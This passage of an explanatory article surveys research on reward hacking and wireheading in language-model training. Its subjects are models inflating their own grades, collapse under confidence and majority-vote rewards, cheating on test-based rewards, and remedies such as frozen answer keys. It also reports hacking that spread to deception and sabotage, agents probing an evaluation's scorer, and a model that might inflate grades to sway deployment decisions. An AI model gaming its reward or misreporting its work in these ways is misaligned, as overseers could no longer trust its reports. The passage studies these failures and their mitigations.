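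However, He and colleagues found that incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning, perhaps because the attempts that agree also share useful habits, such as finishing the calculation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which examines when such rewards can replace checking, still describes the question as unsettled.

### Models that grade their own work

Grading itself gives a model direct control over its reward, whereas rewards based on confidence or agreement give it only indirect control. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to decide whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds and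 cycled through 100 examples.

They compared three conditions.

- In the control condition, the model did the task and an outside score set its reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own work from 0 to 1, but the outside score still set the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy.

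Grade inflation was worst for summaries, at about 0.92, compared with about 0.20 for film reviews. When its own grade set the reward, Llama soon gave its summaries nearly full marks, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy reached about 0.20 in the control condition, so the model in the selfgrade condition was exaggerating its ability and had mostly stopped doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

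In the honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. On these figures, control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence the models already had. Some of it may come from the scoring, because a good summary can share few words with the reference and so get a low ROUGE score. A model that graded such a summary highly wouldn't necessarily be overconfident. The honest condition also didn't reward the model for grading accurately, so its grades had little reason to improve.

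Africa and Ting support the experiment with a short proof. Suppose that one action always produces a reward of 1, and that honest work produces at most r, which is less than 1. Taking the first action forever gives a return of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Doing one step of honest work and then taking that action forever gives at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

The difference is at least 1 − r, so an agent that maximises its return never works honestly. If honest summaries earn 0.2, the agent gives up 0.8 in reward for each one it writes. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker had to become confident enough that a delusion box existed before using it, but here the experimenters supplied one.

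A model asked for a grade will sometimes give a high one, and training then strengthens whatever it did to earn that reward, which is how Turner says reward works. So the models didn't need to reason any of this out. As with Metoyer's button, tampering took only one step.

### Which of these failures are wireheading

The inflated grades are wireheading. A grade is supposed to measure how good the work is, but the model gave a false one, much as the corridor robot might hold a picture of a coin in front of its camera.

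Collapse under self-certainty is better described as reward hacking without tampering. The model becomes more confident, and the program measures that confidence accurately. As with the noisy TV, the mistake is in the designer's assumption, in this case that confident answers are correct.

Majority voting is harder to classify. The program counts the votes correctly, which suggests that the model is hacking the reward without tampering with it. But the winning answer also serves as the answer key, so the model can change the key by changing its answers. Someone who thinks of the reward as a comparison with a correct answer could reasonably call this wireheading.

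Africa and Ting think the distinction matters because the remedies differ. The remedy for reward hacking is a reward that describes the goal better, and the remedy for wireheading is a design in which the agent can't control its reward. Majority voting doesn't fit this neatly either. As described below, Shafayat and colleagues stabilised it by taking the answer key out of the model's control, without describing the goal any better.

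### Cheating on a reward from outside

A reward from outside the model avoids these particular collapses. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model rewarded for passing tests kept writing answers of 5,300 to 5,800 tokens, whether it wrote 8, 12 or 16 answers per problem. But its training problems included many extra test cases, meant to catch wrong programs that would otherwise have passed. Without enough tests, a model can also hack an external reward.

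Africa and Ting mention a robot gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They call this reward hacking, but it is wireheading under the broader definition used for the corridor robot, because the gripper interfered with what the camera saw.

The main difference is that a model can find a way to cheat more easily when it grades itself. To cheat on a set of tests, it has to come across a program that passes without working, and careful engineers can write tests that reject many such programs. A model that grades itself can always give a higher grade, however carefully the grading instructions are written, as long as the grade is the reward.

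Cheating on an external reward may still be more dangerous than cheating on a self-generated one. A model that answers 1 to every question is obviously useless, whereas one that has learned to cheat on programming tests may remain very capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards in training also became more likely to misbehave in other ways, including deception and sabotage. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents which had attacked outside systems during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

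Anthropic's result also casts some doubt on the first step of the argument for intrinsic reward, that a policy trained on one reward keeps only what that reward needed. These models learned something broader than a trick for passing tests, and it carried over to situations where nobody wanted it, so broad transfer is not always an advantage. The experiments on confidence, voting and self-grades didn't test for similar transfer, so they don't show whether a model that inflates its own grades would also become less trustworthy elsewhere.

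### Stopping early and freezing the judge

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with their correct answers, and tracked the model's score on them. The score peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a model saved at that point was close to its best on all of them. This method needs very few answers, but they have to come from outside the model.

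A fixed answer key also worked. Before training, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model answer each problem several times and stored its most common answer. Training with this key was much more stable. The model did about as well as it had with a key that changed during training, so updating the key seems to have added little except a way to exploit the reward. A model that answers 1 to every problem gets little reward from a fixed key, because it matches only the problems whose stored answer is 1. The drawback is that the original model's mistakes stay in the key, however much the model improves.

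Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. One way they chose these problems was by how often the model's attempts agreed, which requires no real answers. The model trained on these problems three times over without collapsing, and it scored about as well as a model trained on real answers to the whole set. Its reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little to gain from cheating. They warn that longer training could still lead to collapse.

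Very small sets of problems seem safe for a similar reason. When the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer to nearly every problem, which left it nothing more to learn from. Its accuracy stayed high because it had settled on each answer separately. He et al. also report that small datasets prevent collapse.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another approach, which uses reworded versions of the training questions. Performance declined sharply in all three Qwen models trained with ordinary majority voting, but remained stable with the reworded questions. Rewording should make it harder for a model's answers to match just because of how a question is phrased. In principle, though, a model that answered 1 to both versions of every question would still produce perfectly matching answers.

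### Repairing a reward for confidence

Confidence rewards have proved harder to fix. Jin and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the model trained on self-certainty then scored 13.0% at step 80. They compare this with 9.3% at step 200 without the penalty, which exaggerates the benefit because the second model had trained for much longer. They conclude only that the penalty slows the collapse without preventing it. Making the model's choices more random during training raised the peak score to 15.8%, but the score still fell to 11.0%.

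The model can recover if training switches early enough to a reward for passing tests. Training on self-certainty for 50 steps before the switch did little harm, but the model reached only 12.5% when the switch came at step 80 and 12.0% when it came at step 105. Recovery was better after some of the other confidence rewards. A model trained for low token entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%, although its answers had lost just as much variety.

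Sometimes a designer can find the particular flaw and correct it. Wen and colleagues' reward favours answers that would change the model's weights least, which they measure by the size of a gradient. Long answers get smaller gradients even when they are no better, because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. In their measurements, the size was about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and about 90 for answers of 1,000 tokens. A model could therefore earn more just by writing more. Multiplying by the square root of the length removes the advantage:

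180 × √250 ≈ 2,850 and 90 × √1,000 ≈ 2,850.

Without this correction, the three-billion-weight model's answers kept getting longer, and its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell to 0.08%, compared with 81.8% with the correction. The seven-billion-weight model scored about the same either way. The correction closes one loophole that Wen and colleagues knew about, and they acknowledge that a model might find others.

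Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied the model instead of the reward. They first trained models on eight problems with correct answers. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps to approach its maximum training reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. A Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The researchers interpret Llama's faster rise as memorisation. Its reasoning often didn't support its answers, even when the answers were right.

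They then trained an untuned Llama model on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. This let the model generalise from few problems, from partly wrong answers and from rewards based on its own outputs, none of which had worked before. Examples containing only final solutions did not have this effect. So part of a model's protection against a weak reward may come from what it can already do before reinforcement learning.

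### When a grade has other uses

Separating the grade from the reward is the most direct remedy for inflated self-grades. This removed the inflation for film reviews and arithmetic, and reduced it from about 0.92 to 0.55 for summaries. But the model then needs another source of reward. In Africa and Ting's honest condition, that source was the outside score that a self-grade is meant to replace.

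Africa and Ting also warn that separating a model's grades from its reward may not be enough if the model understands its situation. Such a model might realise that people use its grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it, or which of its outputs to include in future training. It could then inflate its grades to influence those decisions, even if the grades had no effect on its reward. Their experiment couldn't test this, because it used two fairly small models and gave the grades no consequences beyond the reward.
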